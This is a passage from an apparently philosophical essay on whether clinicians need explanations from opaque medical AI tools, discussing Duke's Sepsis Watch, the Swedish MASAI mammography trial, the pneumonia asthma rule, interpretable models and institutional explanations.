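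A physician also relies on other people when using a laboratory test. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence, and argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because an expert does, even if the person has never seen the evidence and could not assess it. In large scientific collaborations, members depend on one another because nobody has all the evidence for the joint result. Hardwig thought this meant that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the knower is the group.

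Durán describes the same division of labour in software, where teams use modules that others wrote and statistical methods that others tested, and one member may notice what another overlooks. The description also fits Duke, where the nurses knew how to check an alert against the notes but relied on other clinicians for the threshold and on analysts for the share of alerts that were correct. Together, the three groups knew when an alert warranted a phone call and why.

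This kind of knowledge depends on people passing it on. A nurse who has never heard the 20% figure cannot rely on the analysts for it, however well they have established it. Hardwig's argument shows that a hospital can know something that none of its members knows, but whether a particular hospital does depends on its meetings, training and records.

### When nobody understands the network

A more serious objection is that there may be nobody who can explain an opaque network's results. A physician who wonders about a strange lactate result can phone the laboratory, where somebody understands the assay (the chemical procedure behind the test) and can say what might have interfered with it. The physician's ignorance is harmless because someone else understands the test. Durán and Jongsma concede that an opaque network may have no such expert, since they define a black box as a system that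 "no human or group of humans" can closely examine. Sharing knowledge within a hospital does not help if nobody there or elsewhere understands the network.

Defenders of opaque tools can reply with London's examples of drugs. A hundred years ago, nobody in the pharmacy could have explained to a doctor how aspirin works. Anaesthetists have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still cannot fully explain how they abolish consciousness. But they know the right dose, the warning signs and which patients are at risk, and they watch the patient throughout the operation. Doctors and patients ultimately depend on people who ran trials and kept records, and most patients rightly find that good enough.

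This reply seems to me to succeed against the claim that someone must understand the mechanism before anyone may rely on it. But a smaller problem remains, because a hospital may be unable to find out why an opaque network gave a particular absurd result, and able to establish only that such errors are rare. With an assay, the laboratory can often find out what went wrong with that sample.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find two further weaknesses in the comparison with drugs. First, how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it, whereas aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature. A hospital today can sometimes choose a model that its staff can follow, but a doctor in 1920 had no better-understood aspirin to choose. Second, many opaque algorithms change as they take in new information, while aspirin's mechanism stays the same.

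A hospital can partly address the second problem by not letting a model update itself, but an unchanged model is still exposed to dataset shift. A model's reliability can also depend on where it is used. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. That doesn't prove the system wrong, since the local clinicians may have been, but its reliability in American hospitals was clearly not enough to show that it would be reliable in Danish ones.

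Clinicians can check whether a tool remains reliable by continuing to compare its alerts with diagnoses. At Duke, for example, seven red cards a day make about 210 alerts a month, of which 42 should be correct. Chance alone would rarely move the number of correct alerts by more than about 12. If the tool's positive predictive value fell by half, the number would drop to about 21, and anyone making the comparison would probably notice within a month, without knowing anything about the network.

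A fault confined to a small group of patients is much harder to detect. If the group accounts for one alert in fifty, the hospital needs about four years to collect 210 alerts from that group. Laboratories can check an analyser every morning by running a sample of known value through it, but a hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes, which treatment can change. If staff treat a patient promptly after a correct alert, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look false. Monitoring therefore answers the objection for large, general losses of accuracy, but only weakly for losses confined to a small group. Retraining the model to correct a fault can also make some of what staff have learned about the model out of date.

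### The Swedish mammography trial

The case for validation without explanation now has a large trial of the kind London asked for. The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening.

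The software, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* explains that the makers calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score. Sending only the top tenth to a second reader would cut the average number of readings from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the actual reduction in workload as 44%, so nearly all of the saving can be attributed to the hospital acting on a score without an explanation.

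The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and the result only just met that standard. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" goes too far, because the data are also compatible with an 18% rise.

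The other results favour AI more clearly. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. That works out to roughly 340 cancers found with AI and 260 without. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, despite the 80 extra cancers found at screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm, so the gain for patients is likely to be smaller than the gain in detection.

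MASAI is still strong evidence that a hospital can show an opaque tool to be safe, and probably useful, without explaining it. It is weaker evidence about Sepsis Watch, because Transpara gave the radiologists more than a score. The software also marks suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions on the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study that used a version with the same algorithm, reports that each marked region has its own score and that detailed information on the training data is proprietary. The marks do not explain why the software flagged a region, but they show radiologists where to look, and radiologists can then judge the region themselves. The Duke nurses had no such marks and had to search the whole chart. MASAI also did not compare Transpara with a version that explained its output, so it cannot show whether explanations would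 have improved the results.

### Decisions that patients share

Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that a clinician and a patient are supposed to make together. He borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her what the side effects are and that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is likely to turn out better for her than a less drastic one, which is probably the first thing she would ask.

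The 2025 review responds that a doctor who has other grounds for the recommendation can discuss those with the patient and does not need the system's reasons. A doctor who has no other grounds could not assess an explanation from the system, so it would not help. The review also notes that patients regularly consent to treatment for illnesses whose cause nobody can identify.

I don't think the dilemma covers every case. A doctor with no independent reason to prefer the operation might still recognize a mistake in the system's reasons, for instance if the ranking relied heavily on a family history that belonged to another patient. The comparison with unexplained illness is also slightly flawed, because a patient whose illness has no known cause can still learn why her doctor recommends one treatment over another.

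Durán and Jongsma's position is closer to Holm's than their title suggests. They think reliability justifies believing an output but never, by itself, acting on it. Their example is a tool that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can trust the tool completely, and no explanation of its score would settle which group is right.

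Proponents of this view would say that the woman in the breast cancer case lacks choice more than explanation. They would want the system to offer several suitable treatments with their risks, so that she and her doctor can weigh them by her own values. That would help, provided she knows what the system ranks them by. A list ordered by expected years of life may be a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. The developers can tell her how they ordered the list even if nobody can explain the network.

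## The case that clinicians need the model's reasons

A doctor can know how often a tool is right and still not know whether it is right about a particular patient. Some philosophers think a good track record cannot make up for this. Computer scientists who build medical models have the more practical worry that a tool can pass its accuracy tests and still be dangerous.

### Right by luck

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. They argue that even if its prediction is correct, he doesn't know the patient's risk, because his belief is true only by luck.

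Many philosophers hold that knowledge excludes luck of this kind. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, and a fairly good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes the connection between the belief and the truth in these cases as accidental.

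A reliable AI system is much better than a stopped clock, so the argument needs a stricter test than being right most of the time. Schmidt and colleagues use a version of philosophers' safety condition. In its usual form, a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. A lottery shows how safety differs from reliability. If there are a million tickets, someone who believes her ticket has lost is almost certainly right. But many people would hesitate to say she knows it before she sees the result, because everything would seem the same to her if she had won.

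According to Schmidt and colleagues, the doctor's knowledge suffers because the system is opaque, it might malfunction, he cannot check whether its output is correct, and the stakes are high. These features make each other worse. If the system malfunctions, its risk figure may look like any other, and cancer can take years to return, so the doctor won't find out in time. The stakes presumably matter because people want a wider margin against error when a mistake could be fatal.

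Schmidt and colleagues' version of the condition, Safety*, depends on whether the belief could easily be false relative to the doctor's perspective. Reliabilists would instead look at how well the system actually performs. For Schmidt and colleagues, evidence of general reliability isn't enough, because it doesn't let the doctor rule out that this prediction is one of the failures.

Put this way, the argument also applies to ordinary lab tests. A physician cannot tell from a potassium result alone whether somebody mixed up the samples, and the stakes can be just as high. If that means she doesn't know the patient's potassium level, then doctors know very little from any test. She can repeat the test, though, while the doctor with the recurrence score has no comparable check. That difference seems to answer the objection, but it makes the argument depend more on the lack of a check than on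 the tool's opacity. A doctor with an opaque tool and a good independent check would be about as well placed as the physician with the potassium result.

It is also unclear how much a doctor needs to know before acting. A red card at Duke could justify a blood test without anyone knowing that the patient was septic. Not knowing matters more when the treatment is hard to undo and the doctor's only reason for it is the model's output, as when a doctor decides whether to give a woman chemotherapy based on a recurrence score alone.

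### What a chart review can check

The nurses at Duke did have a check, which was to read the patient's chart before they phoned. Opponents of compulsory explanation generalise from such checks. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, they think clinicians can exercise reasonable judgement without an explanation because the tool is only one part of a full assessment.

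A chart review removes the luck only if a false alert would usually fail it. Of 100 red cards at Duke, about 20 were correct. Suppose that nurses found support in the chart for 18 of those 20, but also for 64 of the 80 false ones. The review would then pass 82 cards, of which 22% would be correct, barely more than before the review. If a stricter review passed 16 of the correct cards and only 16 of the false ones, half of the cards that passed would be correct. These figures are illustrative.

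Even a strict review gives the physician information about the patient, not about the score. But once she has confirmed signs of sepsis herself, her diagnosis no longer depends on the score, so she is not relying on the luck that worries Schmidt and colleagues.

Luck still plays a part when the model flags a patient who shows no signs of illness yet, which is always the situation in the breast cancer case. A doctor can look up the tumour's size and grade, but these only give another estimate of the risk. If the two estimates differ, the doctor still has to decide which to believe.

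### Disagreeing with a tool

A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask for the colleague's reasons. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue in *Critical Engagement* that doctors should be able to do something similar with an AI model. They call this critical engagement, in which doctors assess why the model made a recommendation, compare its reasons with their own and then decide whether to change their minds.

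In the main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and changes her mind when she learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a disease she had overlooked. If she had found instead that the model had linked ethnicity to the disease by mistake, she could have rejected the recommendation with equal confidence.

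With an opaque model, the same doctor faces a dilemma when the model disagrees with her. If it is more accurate than doctors, sticking to her own judgement means choosing the treatment that is probably worse. If she defers to it, she gives up her judgement without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bernard Williams to say that deferring may alienate her from her own actions. They also quote Kempt and Nagel, who wrote that such a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". The doctor might even make up the missing explanation, and so deceive herself and her patient.

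Records of how accurate doctors and the tool are for different groups of patients would sometimes show which to follow. But they would not have helped with the overlooked disease, because the doctor could not have learned from them what she had missed.

Lim and colleagues also think that clinicians and researchers can learn from a model's reasons. They cite a model that predicted patients' outcomes after cardiac arrest. In a subgroup who did well on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was associated with the outcome. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for choosing patients for the machine. An explanation can also help an experienced nurse who can't explain a hunch. If the model's prediction matches the hunch and its explanation identifies an unusual breathing pattern, the nurse can look for that pattern in later patients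 and describe it to others. This would add to practice, which often leaves people with skills they can't put into words.

However, the model's reasons may make no sense. Lim and colleagues discuss an example by Muralidharan and others, in which a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man called Hal and gives a lot of weight to his playing badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle, which Hal and his doctor could then discuss. This answer is weak because being fit enough for badminton would seem to count in favour of chemotherapy, so the doctor should probably suspect an error. A doctor who looks for a sensible meaning in every odd explanation will also find one when the recommendation is bad.

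Lim and colleagues consider another objection, that a doctor needs only good reasons for the recommendation, whether or not the model used them, and that a second AI system could supply such reasons. They accept this in principle, but compare a system designed to justify every recommendation to a skilled rhetorician hired to defend all of a doctor's decisions. Patients would be wise to ignore the rhetorician, who would defend her bad decisions as skillfully as her good ones.

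The nurses at Duke, who searched charts for ways to defend an alert, were at some risk of arguing for it whether or not the evidence supported it. But if the hospital lets a nurse report that she found no support for an alert, and lets her drop it, the physician has more reason to listen when she does find something.

Lim and colleagues think that critical engagement gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent models, but that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh that reason. They also accept that critical engagement takes time, which emergency staff may not have, although the chart searches at Duke took time too. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* goes further than Lim and colleagues, contending that proper care obliges physicians to be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations.

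More seriously, their argument applies fully only to interpretable models and to post-hoc explanations that match the original model very closely. They leave open whether anyone can produce such explanations for the most useful models.

### Models that people can follow

Rudin thinks that any explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and hospitals could use the explanation instead. Even if an explanation is right for nine patients in ten, a doctor cannot tell which patients it is wrong for.

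An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while getting the model's reasons wrong. To study COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest, journalists at ProPublica built an approximation that used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Heat maps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not how the model uses them. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for the same photograph, one meant to explain why it might be classified as a Siberian husky and the other why it might be classified as a flute.

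Rudin also points out that users of an opaque model find it hard to combine its output with what they know from elsewhere. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but she suspects that many of them don't know this. A physician has the same problem if she knows that a patient's fast breathing is normal for him because he has chronic lung disease. She should lower the sepsis model's risk estimate only if the model hasn't already allowed for the disease. A list of the model's inputs would help, and a hospital can publish one even for an opaque model. Such a list would have been enough for the judges, but it would not be enough for the physician, because a model can include lung disease as an input and give it hardly any weight.

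Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a hospital's laboratory results, she finds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find and correct errors in the data.

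Rudin's claim is about what often happens, and Duke may be an exception, since its network outperformed the alternatives on the kind of measurements she describes. She allows that some fields might need opaque models but says she has never come across such a field. A hospital would do better to build both an opaque model and an interpretable one and compare them than to assume that either side is right.

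A hospital might also reasonably choose an interpretable model over a slightly more accurate opaque one. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley 2023), a doctoral thesis, includes an article written with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard defending interpretable medical AI. It answers critics who call the preference for such models a "lethal prejudice", on the grounds that patients will die if hospitals turn down the most accurate tool. The three philosophers point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, and that this preference affects how much good a tool does. Suppose an opaque tool detects 90% of cases but clinicians act on only half of its correct alerts, so that 45% of patients with the condition benefit. If an interpretable tool detects 80% and clinicians act on three-quarters of its correct alerts, 60% benefit. The argument depends on clinicians behaving this way, and on their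 being right to trust the tool they can interpret.

### The asthma rule

The best-known example in favour of interpretable models comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s. It trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 for ranking people by risk, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

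Another method produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds in a lecture that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

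Accuracy figures could not have revealed the problem, because the model was tested on how likely patients were to die with the care they had received, while the hospital needed to know how likely they were to die at home. Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma died, but that 20% would have died without intensive care. A model that put their risk at 5% would match the test records, because the patients with asthma in those records had also had intensive care. A model that put their risk at 20%, the correct figure for patients sent home, would score worse on the same test.

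Anyone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could see from the written rule that something was wrong. Knowing where hospitals treated these patients then explained how the rule arose. Both pieces of knowledge came from medicine, not the model, so the rule was useful only to readers who already knew a good deal about the disease and the hospital.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. They decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one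 weight.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of interpretable model to the records of 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. It adds up a separate contribution from each of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature, and from ten pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = baseline + sum of single contributions + sum of pair contributions

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the log-odds to at least −1.2, or a risk of at least about 23%. Because each contribution is separate, a doctor can view it as a graph and delete or redraw it if it is wrong.

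This model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849). Interpretability did not reduce performance on these data, as Rudin would expect. The model had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It had also learned to do so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

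The later discovery also shows a limit of the original rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk by Caruana, the old system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading it gave no hint of a problem there. He believes the neural network had learned these patterns anyway. An interpretable model is therefore only a partial guide to what an opaque one has learned from the same records.

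Large models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built another model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. Their paper discusses the predictions for three patients, and only the six most important contributions to each, rather than trying to go through the whole model. A dangerous mistake among the other contributions could easily go unnoticed.

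### Whether testing would have found it

Someone who thinks validation is enough could reply that the researchers didn't need a readable rule, because an audit of patient subgroups or a prospective trial might also have found the problem.

The most obvious audit, comparing predicted and actual deaths among patients with asthma, would have missed the problem because the model was accurate for this group. Auditors would have had to notice that the model gave these patients a lower risk than others, and then ask whether that made medical sense. They could do this with an opaque model, but only if somebody thought of asthma. To be safe, they could make the same comparison for all 46 inputs, but they would then have produced a rough general explanation of the model, which the audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

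A silent period like the one at Duke would not have helped either. While the tool ran in the background, doctors would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, so the tool's low estimates would still have looked correct.

A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed the harm, because it would have changed the patients' care, but it might easily have missed it. Suppose doctors used the model for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had asthma, and sent those 50 home. If their risk of death rose from 5% to 20%, about eight more of them would die. If the model also prevented eight deaths among the other 950 patients, total deaths would stay at roughly 109, the rate in the original data, and the trial would show no overall harm. The researchers would have had to analyse patients with asthma separately and recruit enough of them to distinguish the extra deaths from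 chance.

They would also have found it only after patients had died. The 1990s project did intend to run a clinical trial, but it left the neural networks out for fear of harming patients. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to change or randomize patients' care just to collect data free of this kind of bias.

The reply therefore works for a general loss of accuracy, which a hospital can detect in its records. But a fault hidden by the patients' treatment won't appear in those records, and a trial may expose it only by harming patients. Reading the model first is an easy precaution, even for those who think, as London does, that trial results should be decisive.

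This kind of fault is most dangerous in a tool that reduces the care patients get. Sepsis Watch mostly added care, so when a patient's score was misleadingly low, nobody phoned about that patient, but the emergency staff still gave their usual attention. A patient sent home because of the pneumonia model's prediction would not have had that protection.

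## The case for explaining the institution rather than the model

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) think clinicians mainly need to know who chose a tool, for what purpose, and whether anyone has checked it on patients like theirs. They call an account of these facts an institutional explanation. A hospital can have an accurate tool, and even a readable explanation of its scores, without having told staff any of this.

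Theunissen and Browning compare accuracy scores and heat maps to a surgical consent form, an example they borrow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient who signs the form before delicate surgery trusts the surgeon because of the years of training, the certification, the oversight by peers and the professional codes. If she didn't trust those, the form would not help.

### What scores and reasons leave out

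Google built a tool to find diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. It was about 90% accurate on the sharp, well-lit, centred photographs its engineers had used. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off centre, and the tool did much worse on them or could not read them at all, which made it a burden to the nurses. If a tool cannot read a fifth of a clinic's photographs and correctly assesses 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for 72 patients in 100, which nobody could calculate from the 90% figure alone.

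This example is a stronger objection to relying on laboratory scores than to validation as London defines it, because a trial in ordinary clinics would have exposed the problem. But clinicians would still need to know which clinics and patients the trial covered. Theunissen and Browning accept Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism as good practice for developers, and object only that it has too little to do with fitting a tool into medical work.

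They object that most post-hoc explanations suit engineers rather than clinicians. A clinician may need a further explanation to understand the first one. She may distrust a correct result because the explanation confuses her, or trust a wrong result because the explanation is clear.

A doctor can sometimes do without an explanation of the model. A doctor using a tool that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, knows that doctors find melanoma mostly by looking and that the tool's makers trained it mostly on photographs of light skin, so she can infer that it is less reliable on dark skin. As Theunissen and Browning point out, a doctor defending her own reliability would give much the same account, describing the cases she trained on, who supervised her and which patients she finds difficult.

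### What an institutional explanation contains

An institutional explanation should cover what the designers wanted the tool to do, how clinicians helped to shape it, how well it works where staff will use it, when to be sceptical and who will keep checking it. It should also cover value judgements. A lower threshold for alerts misses fewer patients but disturbs more healthy ones, and no accuracy figure can settle which matters more. For an imagined tool on a medical ward, it might read like this:

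> This tool estimates the chance that a patient on our medical wards will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. A company built it from the records of six other hospitals. Two of our consultants and a ward sister chose it over a simpler score because it missed fewer patients. From January to March we ran it without showing anyone the results. It flagged 300 of 4,000 patients. Sixty of the 300 deteriorated, and so did 20 patients it had not flagged. Fewer false alarms would have meant missing more patients. The estimate assumes our usual care, so a low score is never a reason to do less. Nobody has tested the tool on pregnant patients. After an alert, a clinician must examine the patient within 30 minutes and, if the patient asks, explain that a computer program prompted the check and that the clinician will decide what to do. The deputy medical director compares alerts with outcomes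 every month and will switch the tool off if fewer than one alert in eight is correct.

A nurse who reads the sample learns that one alert in five is correct and that the tool catches three in four of the patients who deteriorate, but not how the model calculates a score. Duke's Model Facts sheet included some of the same information. The sample adds who chose the tool, what trade-offs they made and what to tell a patient.

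The monthly check matters because an institutional explanation can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an Epic model that predicted which patients would deteriorate rapidly, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed and doctors had better evidence, so hospitals could no longer justify using the model without testing it.

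A study in late 2020 showed that pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in blood by shining light through a finger, often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Engineers know how an oximeter works, but doctors also needed to know that its makers had tested it mostly on white people.

### The asthma rule again

Theunissen and Browning apply their view to the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They argue that a typical post-hoc explanation would only have identified asthma as the main reason for the low score. It could not have revealed the intensive treatment these patients received, because no single input represented it. Doctors given an institutional explanation would have learned that the predictions were based on patients receiving their usual care.

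That sentence would have been very useful, and a hospital could attach it to any model built from the records of treated patients without examining the model. But doctors who took it seriously would not have used the model to decide whom to send home, which was the project's aim. The researchers discovered the danger to patients with asthma by reading a rule, yet Theunissen and Browning doubt that an interpretable system would have helped. They recommend close collaboration between doctors and engineers instead, but that collaboration works better if the doctors have rules like that one to read.

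### How staff account for a tool to each other

An institutional explanation is the same for every patient, but much of the trust in a hospital comes from smaller exchanges between colleagues. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) uses three observational studies of breast cancer care to show how this works. It focuses on organisational accountability, meaning the ways staff show each other that their actions are reasonable and fit how the organisation does things.

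In the first study, two radiologists in the British screening programme read each mammogram. The first wrote a recommendation and a comment on a form, and the second added their own. The comments were only a few words long because the writer could assume a reader with the same training. The second study followed meetings at which a breast cancer team decided on treatment. The responsible doctor gave the patient's history, a radiologist showed the images, a pathologist reported on the tissue, and anyone with relevant knowledge could raise a question. Nurses who attended could not read a mammogram as well as a radiologist, but they learned what a competent reading sounded like and could challenge an odd one. The team's collective understanding depended partly on this ability.

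In the third study, radiologists tried a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms without giving reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own, especially when they disagreed with a mark. One dismissed a mark as an image flaw, having seen the computer mark such flaws before, often along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues call this accumulated knowledge a "biography" of the system. They expect such biographies to be partial and inaccurate, because they come from one person's memory of the tool's behaviour rather than knowledge of how it works.

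The proposed remedy is a shared biography, which the hospital keeps as a record. For each case, it would store the tool's output, what the clinicians did and why, and the true diagnosis once known. A radiologist unsure about a mark could look up similar cases and see how often the tool had been right. If she found none, she would know the case was unusual and the output less trustworthy. Auditors could search the same record for signs that the tool's accuracy was falling.

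Procter and colleagues don't think this makes model explanations unnecessary. They argue that clinicians need a tool to explain its output so that they can explain their own decisions, and that without such explanations it is hard to notice when accuracy varies between kinds of lesion or changes over time. The second argument is weak, since their own shared record would reveal many of these differences. They also argue that the prototype was not adopted partly because it lacked explanations, but the large number of false marks it produced may have been reason enough. Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, also marks regions without explaining why, and radiologists used it successfully.

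### Learning from what colleagues did

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes something similar, called social transparency. Next to a tool's output, the user sees who received earlier outputs, what they did, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) adds that this works whether or not the model is opaque and requires no changes to it.

The researchers developed the idea in four workshops with 21 people from technology companies, then interviewed 29 users and makers of AI systems about an invented case. Each interviewee played a salesperson with an AI tool that recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it. The interviewee named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, shared comments from three of them, and asked for a final price and confidence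 rating.

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price, and the average fell from about $111 to $74. Confidence rose for 24 of them, from an average of 6.4 to 8.3. Several trusted the AI less and themselves more. Participants ranked what colleagues had done and why well above who those colleagues were and when they had done it. Many valued what they called crew knowledge, the informal know-how that a team usually doesn't write down.

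These results show that colleagues' comments influence people, but not that they improve decisions. The invented sale had no correct price, and the researchers wrote the comments themselves. One comment described a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer, and participants took it as permission to offer a discount. Only one participant was a doctor, and Ehsan and colleagues describe their findings as formative rather than as an evaluation.

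The idea still fits Sepsis Watch well. One physician there had noticed that many false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease. A shared record would have made that physician's experience available to every nurse on the team. A nurse with a red card for a patient with chronic lung disease might have seen that colleagues had phoned about six similar patients, five with flare-ups and one with sepsis.

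This works only if the record includes outcomes as well as actions. If two nurses wrongly dismiss an alert and a third follows their example, the next nurse sees three dismissals and may take them for three independent judgements. Participants worried about this kind of groupthink, about staff copying senior people, and about managers using the record to watch staff. One who worked with oncologists doubted that such busy doctors would write comments. An update to the model can also make old entries misleading, so each entry must include the model version it describes.

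### The tool in the consultation

A tool can also change how doctors and patients deal with each other. *Rethinking explainability* (2022) examines this through postphenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how technologies shape what people notice and how they relate to one another. On this view, opacity is one of several features of a tool's influence and need not decide whether doctors may use it. The article concludes that explainability concerns physicians more than patients, and that a lack of it creates no new problem in the encounter between them.

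It is a useful way to look at the phone calls at Duke, where the red card determined which patients a nurse asked about and made physicians defensive. The conclusion about patients is harder to accept. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors told her that an AI system predicted another round would greatly reduce the chance of the cancer returning. They could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it predicted best, what factors it had used or when it had last been evaluated, and she found them very pushy.

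This is one second-hand anecdote, but the patient clearly could have used more information. Most of the missing facts belong in an institutional explanation, though she might reasonably also have wanted to know the factors behind her own prediction, which do not belong there. She was also weighing the misery of more chemotherapy against a longer life, and no explanation could have made that choice for her. The doctors treated the prediction as though it had made that choice, and they might have done the same with a fully transparent model.

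### When the institution is wrong about its model

A hospital can explain itself well and still be mistaken. The researchers on the pneumonia project could have written an impressive and entirely true institutional explanation for their neural network, even though the network would probably have sent patients with asthma home.

A good explanation may even make this worse. *Social Explainability of AI* cites earlier research in which social and organisational explanations proved an effective basis for trust in complex systems. They would presumably create trust in a bad system too. *Explanations as governance?* (2021), which is about online platforms, warns that experts who can give or receive explanations may feel reassured and rely on a system more, while nobody takes responsibility for understanding its social effects.

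Theunissen and Browning can reply that an institutional explanation requires the hospital to admit what is uncertain and commit to audits. That helps if the hospital's claims are specific. Staff can check a claim that 60 of 300 alerts were correct, but not an assurance that the hospital tested the tool rigorously. But audits would not have caught the asthma problem, because the patients' treatment made the predictions look right.

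The better reply is that someone with the right skills should examine the model, or build a readable one from the same records, and that the institutional explanation should report what they found. Theunissen and Browning allow for this, since they accept that engineers may need post-hoc explanations to detect gross errors. On their position, specialists still have to explain the model, but a nurse needs to know only that they did so and what they found.

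### Tools bought from a vendor

Duke could describe Sepsis Watch in detail because its own staff had built it. A hospital that buys a proprietary tool may not know whose records the vendor used, how it defined the condition or which inputs it considered and rejected. The doctors in the chemotherapy story may have had nothing to say because nobody had given their hospital this information.

But much of an institutional explanation is about the hospital and doesn't require the vendor's help. The hospital can run the tool without showing clinicians its alerts, count how many are correct, choose a threshold where the product allows it, and name the person who will check the results. Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often alerts from the second version of Epic's sepsis model were correct at four health systems, although the model is proprietary.

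The hospital cannot discover the vendor's definitions and training data by testing, but it can ask for them before signing a contract and buy another product if the vendor refuses. This works best for large hospitals with a choice of products. If the hospital cannot get this information through bargaining or the law, it can still tell staff what is missing. Theunissen and Browning want an explanation to state when developers did not take some precaution and why clinicians should be more sceptical in certain cases as a result. If the vendor will not say which patients it trained the tool on, telling staff so gives a useful warning to a doctor whose patient is unusual.

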